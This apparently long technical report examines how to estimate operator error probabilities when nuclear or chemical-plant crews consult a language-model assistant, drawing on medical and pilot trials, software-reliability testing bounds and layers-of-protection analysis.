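
A simulated patient like this is given the whole case and tends to pass most of it on, whereas the real participants often left out the symptom that mattered. A simulated operator that received every instrument reading and typed them all into the assistant would have the same problem. But more recent simulators are closer to real users, and one trained for the purpose nearly matched how often people repeat themselves. An analyst could use such a simulator to look for questions the assistant handles badly, as long as nobody treats the simulator's success rate as the crew's.

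### Scoring the outcome

Bean and colleagues could measure how often people failed without grading each reply because, although participants could type anything to the models, the final choice had five options and one right answer. The conditions were also easy to score, even though participants named them in their own words. Software compared them with the doctors' lists and allowed for misspellings. In a check against 200 answers that the researchers had scored by hand, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

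In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students put a question to ChatGPT and could ask up to two follow-up questions. The conversations all differed, but the researchers compared the final recommendation with an answer key and found it correct in 66.7 per cent of the trials they could code. This is strong evidence that failures in open-ended advice can be defined and counted when the task has a definite answer. Partly correct advice is harder to score, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

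In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted plausible false information into a chatbot's replies during live conversations and measured how much of it reached the users' finished work. A simulator trial with planted wrong answers could work the same way.

Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a technical fault had stopped some models from responding in time. This makes sense in a study of conversations, but an HEP for a plant would have to include such cases, because a crew waiting for an answer that never comes may run out of time.

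### Why a test score cannot supply the joint error rate

A model's test score, which engineers can measure in an afternoon, would have been a poor guide to how often users failed in the UK trial. Engineers might put the score into the four-branch formula as the chance of wrong advice and add an estimate of how people respond. The models in the trial failed to name a relevant condition in only 5.1 per cent of the full cases, so even if users had followed every wrong answer, this would have accounted for about 5 failures in 100. The users failed more than 65 times in 100. Nearly all the failures would have to go into the remaining term, for people who fail despite right advice, and the test score does not measure that term.

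Measuring the advice in real conversations only partly helps. In those conversations, the models failed to mention a relevant condition in 27 to 34 per cent of cases, several times the rate in the test. But about half of the users' failures came after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen.

The models' scores on exam questions were also largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, choosing questions that involved conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while fewer than 20 per cent of its users gave a correct answer.

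No general formula can derive the joint error rate of users and model from the model's test score. A perfect score puts no upper limit on the joint rate, because users may leave out the decisive symptom or fail to recognise the right answer. Users may also already know what to do, so a poor score does not guarantee failure. The joint rate depends on how the questions, the replies and the users' judgement vary together, which researchers have to observe in people. The same caution applies to nuclear benchmarks such as *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), because passing an operator's exam does not establish how often operators who consult the model would make errors.

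When the users are experts, their scores come closer to the model's own score but do not always match it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent and those with ordinary resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises similar findings by Liu and colleagues from 52 studies of people and AI in health care. AI generally helped clinicians, but the two together beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

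### Whether newer models change the result

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit. A model that asked for missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation could fix much of what went wrong in the transcripts. The 34.5 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current chatbot.

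Most of the newer evidence comes from tests without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model chose the right level of care in 74 per cent of cases. Newer models were not better overall, although those that reason before answering were better at recognising when a patient could stay at home.

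*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers tested 16 versions of each of 60 cases and collected 960 replies. The product recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 per cent of all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it told patients with impending respiratory failure to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

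In borderline cases, its recommendation was also more likely to change if a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the lower end is a large effect. An operator who mentioned a colleague's doubts about a gauge might sway an assistant in the same way.

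These tests show that newer models can still give wrong advice, but they cannot show what happens to the gap between models and users. The second trial by Qazi and colleagues involved a newer model and real doctors, and it suggests that doctors could still handle flawed advice better. Like most randomised studies, it used fixed written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is closer to a control room, because the system made spoken suggestions while doctors were questioning a simulated patient. None of these studies uses a newer model to repeat Bean and colleagues' comparison of members of the public using a model, the same model alone and a control group.

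### Pilots with a chatbot in the cockpit

The trial closest to plant operation tested pilots. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) put 23 pilots in a flight simulator that recreated the conditions of fatal accidents at a mountain airport. One group had a voice and text assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with access to aircraft manuals and other aviation documents. The other had LISA, a system the researchers built to compare the state of the aircraft with past accidents and issue short warnings without being asked.

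In the first scenario, the engine lost some of its power at take-off. The only visible sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb slowly in very hot air. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36 per cent (probably 4 out of 11) of those with the chatbot.

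Arnold and colleagues attribute two crashes directly to the chatbot's false statements. The other crashes are harder to interpret because no group flew without an assistant. Pilots might have crashed just as often on their own, and the researchers had chosen conditions that had killed people before. The trial therefore gives good evidence that LISA was better than the chatbot in these two scenarios, but hardly any about whether the chatbot was worse than having no assistant.

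It does point to a kind of failure that a test of the chatbot's answers would miss. A chatbot that waits for questions cannot help a pilot who has not noticed that anything is wrong. In the tube-rupture example, an operator who overlooks the falling water level has no reason to ask about it, so the assistant could answer every question correctly without changing the HEP.

The evidence for reactors is thinner still. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on GPT-4o that correctly flagged inconsistent sensor readings, such as a negative flow rate, while a test facility moved from idling to generating power. The researchers checked it in one scenario and did not compare people with and without it. The result shows the model can spot bad readings when given them in an orderly list.

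### Moving a rate from doctors to operators

Nobody has measured how much the 0.38 from the first trial would change for a control-room crew. Some differences between the two settings would raise the rate and others would lower it. An analyst with no nuclear data might still use the figure, since analysts often borrow data from other industries.

The doctors worked alone, with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. A control-room crew under a ten-minute limit has about as little time, but its members can challenge one another. A real plant also keeps producing evidence like that which helped seven Halden crews recover, while a vignette never changes. Both differences suggest a lower error rate for operators. However, the doctors could check a recommendation in their usual reference works, whereas a failed instrument can mislead the assistant and the crew at once, which suggests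 a higher rate for operators.

Even within one industry, researchers do not assume that results carry over. The NRC ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then checked the findings in a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A doctor reading a vignette and an operator watching a reactor differ more than the participants and settings in those experiments did.

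If probability is a degree of belief, the medical rate of 0.38 can still serve as a starting point, but the analyst must decide how much weight to give it. If 20 crews in a simulator received wrong advice and two of them failed, an analyst who counted the medical rate as equivalent to five observations of crews would estimate a failure rate of 0.16 after wrong advice, while one who counted it as equivalent to 50 would estimate 0.30. The doctors' data do not show which weight is right, and with so few crews the choice nearly doubles the estimate.

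## When software was given a failure probability

Nuclear risk analysts faced a similar problem when digital controls began to replace older equipment. A pump fails because its parts wear out, so records of similar pumps are evidence of how often it will fail. But software fails when conditions expose a mistake that has been in every copy of the program since it was installed. Analysts disagreed about whether such a failure could have a probability. Those who thought so had to decide how much testing would support a number.

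### Can a fixed mistake have a probability?

The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) presents the arguments on both sides. The council is an American scientific advisory body, separate from the NRC. Some engineers held that software does not "fail", because nothing in it changes when it gives a wrong result. Others held that a program either works or doesn't, so its reliability can only be one or zero. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program does the same thing every time.

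The usual reply is that chance enters through the inputs. A shutdown program might fail only when the pressure is in a narrow range and the temperature is falling fast. It always fails in that state, but nobody knows when the plant will next be in it. If the plant is in that state in 2 of every 10,000 emergencies, the program's failure probability is 0.0002 per emergency. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call software "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", but add that it receives random inputs from its surroundings, so its errors also occur at random.

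In 2009, Brookhaven National Laboratory reported on a workshop of experts it had run for the NRC. The NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) quotes the experts' conclusion that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", which people describe with probabilities because they cannot account for everything that determines it. The experts also agreed that software failure rates are meaningful and that analysts can include them in models of digital systems. Such a probability is close to the belief reading of an HEP. It reflects ignorance about where the mistakes are as well as about which inputs will arrive.

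The objection from determinism is weaker for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. According to the Nuclear AI Wiki's *Non-Determinism*, the same input can produce different outputs even with this randomness set to zero, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Outgoing and incoming crews could ask the same question minutes apart and get different assessments of the plant. Engineers could therefore ask the assistant one question 1,000 times and count the wrong answers. But they still wouldn't know how often operators will ask that question, which was also the harder problem with ordinary software.

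### The case for a bound

The National Research Council's committee saw three choices for an analyst: estimate a failure probability for the software, assume that it never fails or always fails, or give up probabilistic analysis of the plant. The committee considered the last choice impractical. Many analysts who were reluctant to assign a number left software out of the fault tree. The council pointed out that this is equivalent to assuming that the software never fails.

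The committee concluded that including software failures was better than ignoring them, and that random testing and expert judgement could provide "bounded estimates". Analysts could then vary these estimates to check that their conclusions did not depend too much on them. One member, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, did not agree that assigning probabilities to software was much like assigning them to other rare events.

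The committee's argument applies equally to an analyst who keeps the old HEP after a plant introduces an assistant, but the most pessimistic assumption is harder to apply to an assistant. If shutdown software "always fails", the plant must cope without it. An assistant that always fails gives wrong advice, which can leave the crew worse off than having no assistant, so the matching assumption is that the crew always fails.

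The dispute over software never quite ended. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect are "dead set against" probabilities for design faults and consider them an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number. A subcommittee of the NRC's safety advisers was also sceptical of Brookhaven's proposal to use experts' opinions to turn the number of mistakes in a program into a failure rate, partly because the experts might be biased.

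The reliability of digital controls is still difficult to quantify because operating experience is limited, according to *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026). One current method, set out in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), starts from the human error probabilities of the people who develop the software.

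### What a run without failures supports

Testing offers a bound that depends less on opinion. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so

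upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the true probability were higher than this limit, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20.

| Trials, all without failure | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|
| 14 (the number of Halden crews) | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 |

In the 1990s, measuring the failure probability of the most critical software looked hopeless. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayes' theorem to reach a similar conclusion. If an observer who knew nothing about a program beforehand sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that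 it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only 50%.

Some software is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system with the same target received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 16 days. Computers have also become faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each core of an ordinary processor, so one core could run three million cases in under three hours. If a program has only a few million possible inputs, engineers can test them all and do not need statistics. They cannot do this for free text, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words.

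An assisted crew does not have to meet targets like those for aircraft software. In the event tree for the tube rupture, one of the limits on core damage required only an HEP below 0.25, which eleven crews without a failure would support. But a run without failures is likely only if the crews' true HEP is well below the limit. If it is 0.04, eleven crews have a 64 per cent chance of all succeeding, while 75 crews have a chance of less than 5 per cent. A run with one failure could still support the 0.25 limit, but it would take 18 crews instead of 11.

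This method cannot establish an HEP of 0.001, just as it cannot for unassisted crews. Engineers could easily test the assistant alone in 3,000 conversations, but its score may be a poor guide to how well people perform when they use it, as in the UK medical trial.

### What counts as a representative conversation

The 3/n limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Software engineers call the mix of inputs that a program receives in real use its operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

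Brookhaven's researchers proposed taking part of the profile from the PRA. They would choose an accident scenario, simulate how the temperatures and pressures develop, and feed the readings to the software. The resulting failure probability applies to that scenario. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* describes how they applied the method to a control system at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. The NRC acknowledges that the profiles may not be realistic and that the simulation only roughly approximates the plant.

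The PRA can specify the tube rupture and the instrument readings, but not what an operator will type to the assistant. A representative trial would therefore start with the simulated rupture, let a working crew type whatever it liked, and end when the crew had isolated the generator or run out of time. It would include crews that never consulted the assistant. Questions written by engineers are a poor substitute for the crew's own, because engineers know which reading matters and tend to mention it.

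A small gap in the test can matter more than its size. Suppose that an assistant passes 3,000 test conversations, all of which mention the radiation reading, but that operators leave the reading out in 5 per cent of real conversations. The test supports a limit of 0.001 for the other 95 per cent and none at all for these. The limit for all conversations is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051.

This is about 50 times the limit the engineers would have claimed. Another 3,000 conversations of the same kind would hardly lower it, but 60 conversations without the reading would bring it down to about 0.003 if the assistant passed them all.

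Engineers can also choose difficult cases. The National Research Council describes a proposal to draw random tests from the region between safe and unsafe operation, where a protection system must decide. For the assistant, the equivalent would be ruptures with failed gauges or missing radiation readings. A failure rate from such cases would overstate the rate for ruptures in general. It could serve as a pessimistic bound, or analysts could weight it by the PRA's estimate of how often those conditions occur.

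### Are repeated trials independent?

Running the same scenario many times is easy, but it may add little evidence. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked an assistant based on GPT-4o for the stiffness of a nuclear alloy, Inconel 690, in three different wordings. It answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all reasonable values at room temperature. It never mentioned that the stiffness falls as the metal heats, to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090 °C. An engineer who needed the value for hot metal would have received a wrong value all three times. The questions were also asked in one conversation, so the earlier replies may have influenced the later ones.

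The simulated patients in the UK medical study were similarly uniform. Suppose engineers test 30 scenarios 100 times each and see no failures. If every run of a scenario gives the same result, they have 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.1 instead of 0.001.

Most cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

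effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Even with r at only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the limit is 0.011. Engineers would learn much more from 3,000 different scenarios with one run each.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding answers that vary. An assistant may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, and a test that asks each question only once can miss this.

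A plant might hope to avoid some of this testing by having a second model check the first. Software engineers tried something similar by having separate teams write programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

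If two assistants were each wrong 1 time in 100 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same question 1 time in 10,000. But 300 test questions without a shared error would only support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the rate of shared errors. The plant would need 30,000 such questions to confirm the lower figure, so the second assistant saves no testing unless somebody can justify independence another way.

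### How much evidence survives a change

When safety-critical software fails a test, engineers correct the mistake and start counting failure-free tests again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini defend this rule because a bad correction can do unlimited harm. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without failure. An assistant can change in more ways than a shutdown program, and some of the old evidence may still apply after a change.

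| What changes | Evidence that may survive | Evidence the plant needs again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Scenarios, crews' opening questions, rules for judging success | The replies, the follow-up questions and the crews' success rate |
| The instructions given to the model | The same | The same, because a short instruction can affect every reply |
| The documents it draws on | Results for questions that do not involve the new documents | Results for questions that do, and a check that the assistant still finds the right document |
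| Users' habits | The assistant's replies to the old questions | The questions crews now ask, how often they check the answers, and their success rate |

The supplier's record might seem to offer a shortcut. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for it. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five harmless updates, the chance that the sixth is also harmless is therefore 6 in 7, or about 86 per cent. Suppose that crews have an HEP of 0.01 after a harmless update and 0.4 after a harmful one. The HEP that the analyst should expect is

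(6 ÷ 7) × 0.01 + (1 ÷ 7) × 0.4 = 0.066.

Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the update. The formula probably gives too high a value for a supplier that tests its updates well, but the analyst would need evidence of those tests to use a lower one. Success with other customers would not be enough. The National Research Council warned that experience with commercial equipment elsewhere may not be equivalent, and that the same programmable device may have a different failure probability in each application.

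### Freezing, retesting and monitoring

Freezing the version deals with the first two kinds of change. The assistant's replies would still vary, but statistical evidence only requires their probabilities to stay the same. However, the plant would have to forgo improvements to the model, including fixes for faults it already knew about. Freezing the documents is less attractive because the assistant would give outdated advice once the plant replaced a pump or revised a procedure. The plant also cannot freeze its operators' habits.

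Retesting allows the plant to accept updates. Software can put thousands of stored questions to a new version overnight, but somebody must judge the answers. If an expert needs five minutes for each conversation, 3,000 conversations take 250 hours and three million take 250,000 hours. Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking a program's answers can take much longer than producing them. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini write that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and how the results are judged matter more.

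An automatic grader that randomly missed half of the wrong answers would double the limit, from 0.001 to 0.002 after 3,000 clean conversations. A grader that always missed a particular kind of error would be much worse, because no number of extra tests would reveal that error. This could easily happen if the grader were a language model with the same gap in its knowledge as the assistant.

Monitoring can track changes in operators' habits as well as in the assistant, but it finds a problem only after the assistant has begun to cause it. If the rate of bad answers rose from 1 to 5 in 100, it would take about 60 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one bad answer, and one would not prove that the rate had risen. Tube ruptures are so rare that a plant would probably see no real cases. The records are more useful as a source of test questions, because engineers can check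 whether operators have started to phrase their questions differently and add the new wordings to the test.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Idaho National Laboratory that combines testing before use with checks afterwards. The framework divides a language model's life into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, developers choose from three types of evaluation. Verification checks whether they built the system correctly, validation checks whether it works as intended, and benchmarking compares it with other systems or earlier versions. Each type has an automated form and a form that involves people, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation across the four phases.

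For an assistant already in use, GAINE includes automated requalification tests, continuous monitoring, periodic audits of how people work with it, and comparisons with its past performance to detect drift. Boring and colleagues want people to take part whenever safety is at stake or there is no objective measure of a correct answer. In tests of MIRACLE, a small language model for searching nuclear documents, they found that good automated scores did not always mean that users got good results or trusted the model.

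GAINE would, for example, help a plant notice that it had never tested its assistant with operators. But it specifies no sample sizes, pass marks or failure probabilities, so a plant could complete all 24 kinds of evaluation and still be unable to support an HEP. The most direct source of an HEP would be the deployment-phase user tests, if they involved representative accidents and enough crews.

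Boring and colleagues also allow lighter checks when a well-tested model receives a minor update. This makes sense for a tool that searches old records, but it conflicts with Littlewood and Strigini's rule for safety-critical software. The size of an update also doesn't reliably predict its effects on a language model. The plant could instead choose its checks based on the HEP in its PRA. If the PRA already sets the crew's failure probability to 1, light checks are enough for the risk estimate, because no update can push the true probability higher. If the PRA uses an HEP of 0.04, the plant needs results from about 75 new crews with no failures, or a good argument that the old results still apply.

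## Crediting an operator's response to an alarm

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots often rely on an operator to respond to an alarm, but they seldom estimate that operator's HEP in detail. They usually check whether the plant would be safe enough if the operator failed 1 time in 10. If it would, they only need evidence that the true HEP is no higher than 0.1. This is the strongest practical argument for a bounding estimate, and the argument could still hold for an operator with a language-model assistant, provided that wrong advice does not push the HEP above 0.1.

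### Multiplying the barriers

The usual method is layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk assessment that covers one accident scenario at a time. The analyst estimates how often the scenario begins, multiplies this by the probability that each barrier fails when needed, and compares the resulting frequency with a target.

Suppose that a chemical reactor loses its cooling once in ten years. A temperature alarm sounds, and the operator has to shut off the feed. If the operator fails, a relief system should release the pressure safely, but it fails 1 time in 100. With the usual value for the operator, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

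0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

Without any credit for the operator, the middle value becomes 1 and the result is 0.001 per year.

The analyst can also run the calculation backwards to find the highest HEP that still meets the target:

break-even HEP = target ÷ (frequency of upsets × failure probabilities of the other barriers).

| Target, per year | Break-even HEP | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
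| 0.001 | 1 | The plant passes even if the operator always fails |
| 0.0003 | 0.3 | A pessimistic value may be enough |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | The plant passes only if the usual value is not too low |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | The usual credit is too small, so the plant needs more protection |

If the target is 0.0001, the usual HEP of 0.1 just meets it, with no margin for other failures. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) points out that the sensor, the alarm and the valve can fail as well as the operator. If that equipment fails 2 times in 100, the whole barrier fails about 12 times in 100 and the plant misses its target. To meet the target, the operator's HEP would have to be about 0.08 or lower.

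### Why the credit usually stops at a factor of ten

The 0.1 figure is closely tied to IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for instrumented safety systems in process plants. Under its guidance, which the Energy Institute quotes, a plant can claim that an operator's alarm response reduces risk by a factor of up to ten without meeting the standard's full requirements. For a larger claim, the sensor, the alarm, the human response and the equipment the operator uses must all meet those requirements. Even for a factor of ten, the plant should document the response, show that the operator has enough time to respond, and train the operator.

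That wording comes from the first edition, published in 2003. The second edition, from 2016, is still current, and the IEC (2026) sells it with a 2017 amendment to Part 1. In the second edition, the old guidance in Part 2 became an annex, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *New IEC 61511 requirements* notes that only Part 1 is compulsory. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still applies the limit of ten. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020, an alarm function credited with more than a tenfold risk reduction counts as a safety instrumented system that includes the operator.

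If the operator needed an assistant to choose the right action, the assistant would presumably be part of that function too. To claim a factor of 100, the plant would then have to show that the assistant met the standard, which would be very hard for a system that answers in free text.

Instead of 0.1, some companies give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of 100, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). In the reactor example, these choices give results from 0.001 to 0.00001 per year for the same plant. HSE's *Control systems* describes 0.1 as typical for a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care.

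Some plants have tested the value. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports drills at three companies in which a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The drills covered 12 alarms, each tested 5 to 12 times. Operators had 10 to 30 minutes to respond and took between two and seven on average, and nobody failed.

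Five tests without a failure support an upper limit of 0.45 on the failure probability, so most single alarms were tested far too few times to confirm 0.1. All 98 tests together support a limit of 0.03. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise the limit to 0.06, still below 0.1. But pooling the tests assumes that operators handle the different alarms equally well. The card also told operators about the alarm, so the drills could not measure how often they would miss one.

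### Keeping, raising or dropping the 0.1

The closest precedent for an assistant is software that helps operators fill fuel tanks. It may track tasks, warn when a transfer is nearly finished or detect a stuck gauge. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance on preventing tank overfills, calls such aids useful but does not accept them as barriers, because they do not meet IEC 61511 and usually depend on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. An analyst may count them only as part of the case for that operator's reliability. The guidance also warns about operators coming to rely on an "assist" function to know when to act.

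By the same reasoning, a plant could not claim 0.1 for the operator and another 0.1 for the assistant. A barrier has to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. An assistant that only answers questions helps with deciding what to do.

Whether the plant may keep 0.1 as the operator's failure probability depends on how much the response relies on the assistant. Bridges and colleagues accept this value without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, does not need other people for a critical response, and can see whether the action is working. An operator who uses the assistant only to find the right page of the instructions could still meet these conditions.

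The time available must also cover any questions to the assistant. Suppose the operator has 20 minutes from the moment the temperature crosses its limit, and needs 17 to notice the alarm, decide and act. If questioning the assistant takes another four minutes, the response gets no credit.

If the conditions do not hold, the plant can calculate an HEP. Bridges and colleagues use a method based on SPAR-H, which starts from 0.0008, the lowest error rate they consider possible. They multiply it by the usual kind of performance shaping factors and by a factor for practice:

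practice factor = (250 ÷ n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n ÷ 1,000)²,

where n is how often each operator practises or performs the response in a year. With one practice a year and everything else nominal, the HEP is 0.022. An analyst who rated the assistant as a misleading interface would multiply this by 20 and get 0.44. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit above 0.1, so the operator would drop out of the calculation.

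With monthly practice, however, the same misleading interface gives an HEP of 0.099, and the plant may claim the full factor of ten again. That credit makes sense for a badly labelled valve, because operators learn which way it turns, but less so for an assistant that is usually right in drills, because practice could teach operators to stop checking its answers.

Analysts also disagree about values above 0.1. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) reviewed industry studies in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* and considered 0.3 reasonable for one alarm response if the operator had nothing else to do. In the reactor example, 0.3 gives a frequency of 0.0003 per year, and no credit gives 0.001. The choice matters if the target lies between those frequencies, but a plant with a target of 0.0001 misses the target either way.

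The case for giving the operator's response no credit is clearest when the operator has to diagnose a fault that nobody has planned for. Bridges and colleagues class such diagnosis as "Beyond LOPA" and do not allow it as a barrier. An assistant that accepts any question might be most helpful in this situation, but the plant would have no drills of the response and no agreed instructions to compare with the advice. The plant can still provide the assistant and set the operator's HEP to 1, so that the analysis does not count on a successful response.

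### Barriers that fail together

LOPA is simple because it assumes that barriers fail independently. An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 shows what can happen when they do not. A tank was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck. Brazier (2011), in *Buncefield why did it happen*, recounts from the official report that an independent switch should have stopped the flow but was inoperable, so nothing alerted the control room. The tank overflowed, and the petrol vapour exploded. An analysis by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, shows that the level alarms used the same gauge and so were useless once it stuck. The gauge had stuck so often before that staff had started timing the filling of tanks with alarm clocks.

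An assistant that read only that gauge would have reported a normal level however well it reasoned. In the reactor example, suppose that one upset in five starts with a stuck temperature sensor that also feeds the alarm and the assistant. The operator gets no warning in those cases and fails every time. The average HEP is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28,

and the vessel bursts almost three times as often as the target of 0.0001 allows. Colin Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, takes a strict view of such sharing. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, writes that HSE would not accept credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor, because the barrier is not independent.

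Two barriers can also depend on the same adviser. Of the 15 industry studies that Chambers and colleagues examined, 11 credited an operator's response to each of two alarms. Suppose the reactor has a second alarm, a different person responds to it, and each person fails 1 time in 10. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 100. Suppose instead that both consult the same assistant, and that in 5 upsets out of 100 it gives them the same wrong advice and both follow it. If each still fails 1 time in 10 overall, they fail together more than 5 times in 100, and the second person reduces the risk by a factor of about two instead of ten.

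An analyst who cannot estimate this overlap can safely credit only one of the two responses. The two people cannot both fail more often than either one does, so this sets an upper limit on the frequency, however strongly the responses depend on each other. In this example, that limit is 0.0001 per year.

### Leaving the number out

An analyst who omits the operator because the 0.1 is doubtful still assumes a probability, which depends on where the operator appears in the calculation. Leaving out the operator as a barrier is equivalent to multiplying by 1, which assumes that the operator always fails. Leaving out an operator's mistake as a cause of accidents is equivalent to adding 0, which assumes that the mistake never happens.

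Chambers and colleagues found an example of the second kind. One company's study of a fuel tank did not consider that an operator might fail to divert the flow to the next tank. Such an omission can matter more than the value for the alarm response. In the reactor example, suppose that an operator's mistake during normal work also causes a loss of cooling once in 20 years. Bridges and colleagues do not allow credit for the same operator's later response, because fatigue or a misunderstanding may have caused the first error and persist. These upsets therefore add

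0.05 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year,

which is five times the original result.

An assistant that operators consult all day may also affect both how often upsets occur and how operators respond to them, because some of its advice is given during normal work. An analyst who considers the assistant only after an alarm is therefore assuming that its advice never causes one.

### Objections to a cautious value

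The main objection to bounding estimates is that they may be less cautious than they look. Bridges and colleagues write that, even with excellent control of working conditions, people fail to diagnose and respond to a critical alarm about 1 time in 10, or a little less often, which would make 0.1 close to the best a plant can expect. They describe poor procedures (a multiplier of 20) and slight fatigue (a multiplier of 2) as normal for the industry, and with one practice a year, these multipliers give an HEP of 0.88. The drills suggest a much lower value, but only for prepared responses to a short list of alarms. An HEP of 0.1 is therefore defensible for a well-rehearsed response but probably too low for an improvised one.

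Even an HEP of 1 may not be the worst case, because it covers only the failure to act. Suppose the assistant mistakes a pressure release for a leak and advises the operator to isolate the relief system. If operators do this in 2 upsets out of 100 and never shut off the feed in time, the frequency becomes

0.1 × (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.003 per year.

This is three times what the analyst had thought was the upper limit. So Hildebrandt's advice to use pessimistic values where data are lacking protects a plant only if the analyst has also considered what else a misled operator might do. An interlock that stopped anyone from isolating the relief system during an upset would make the old limit valid again.

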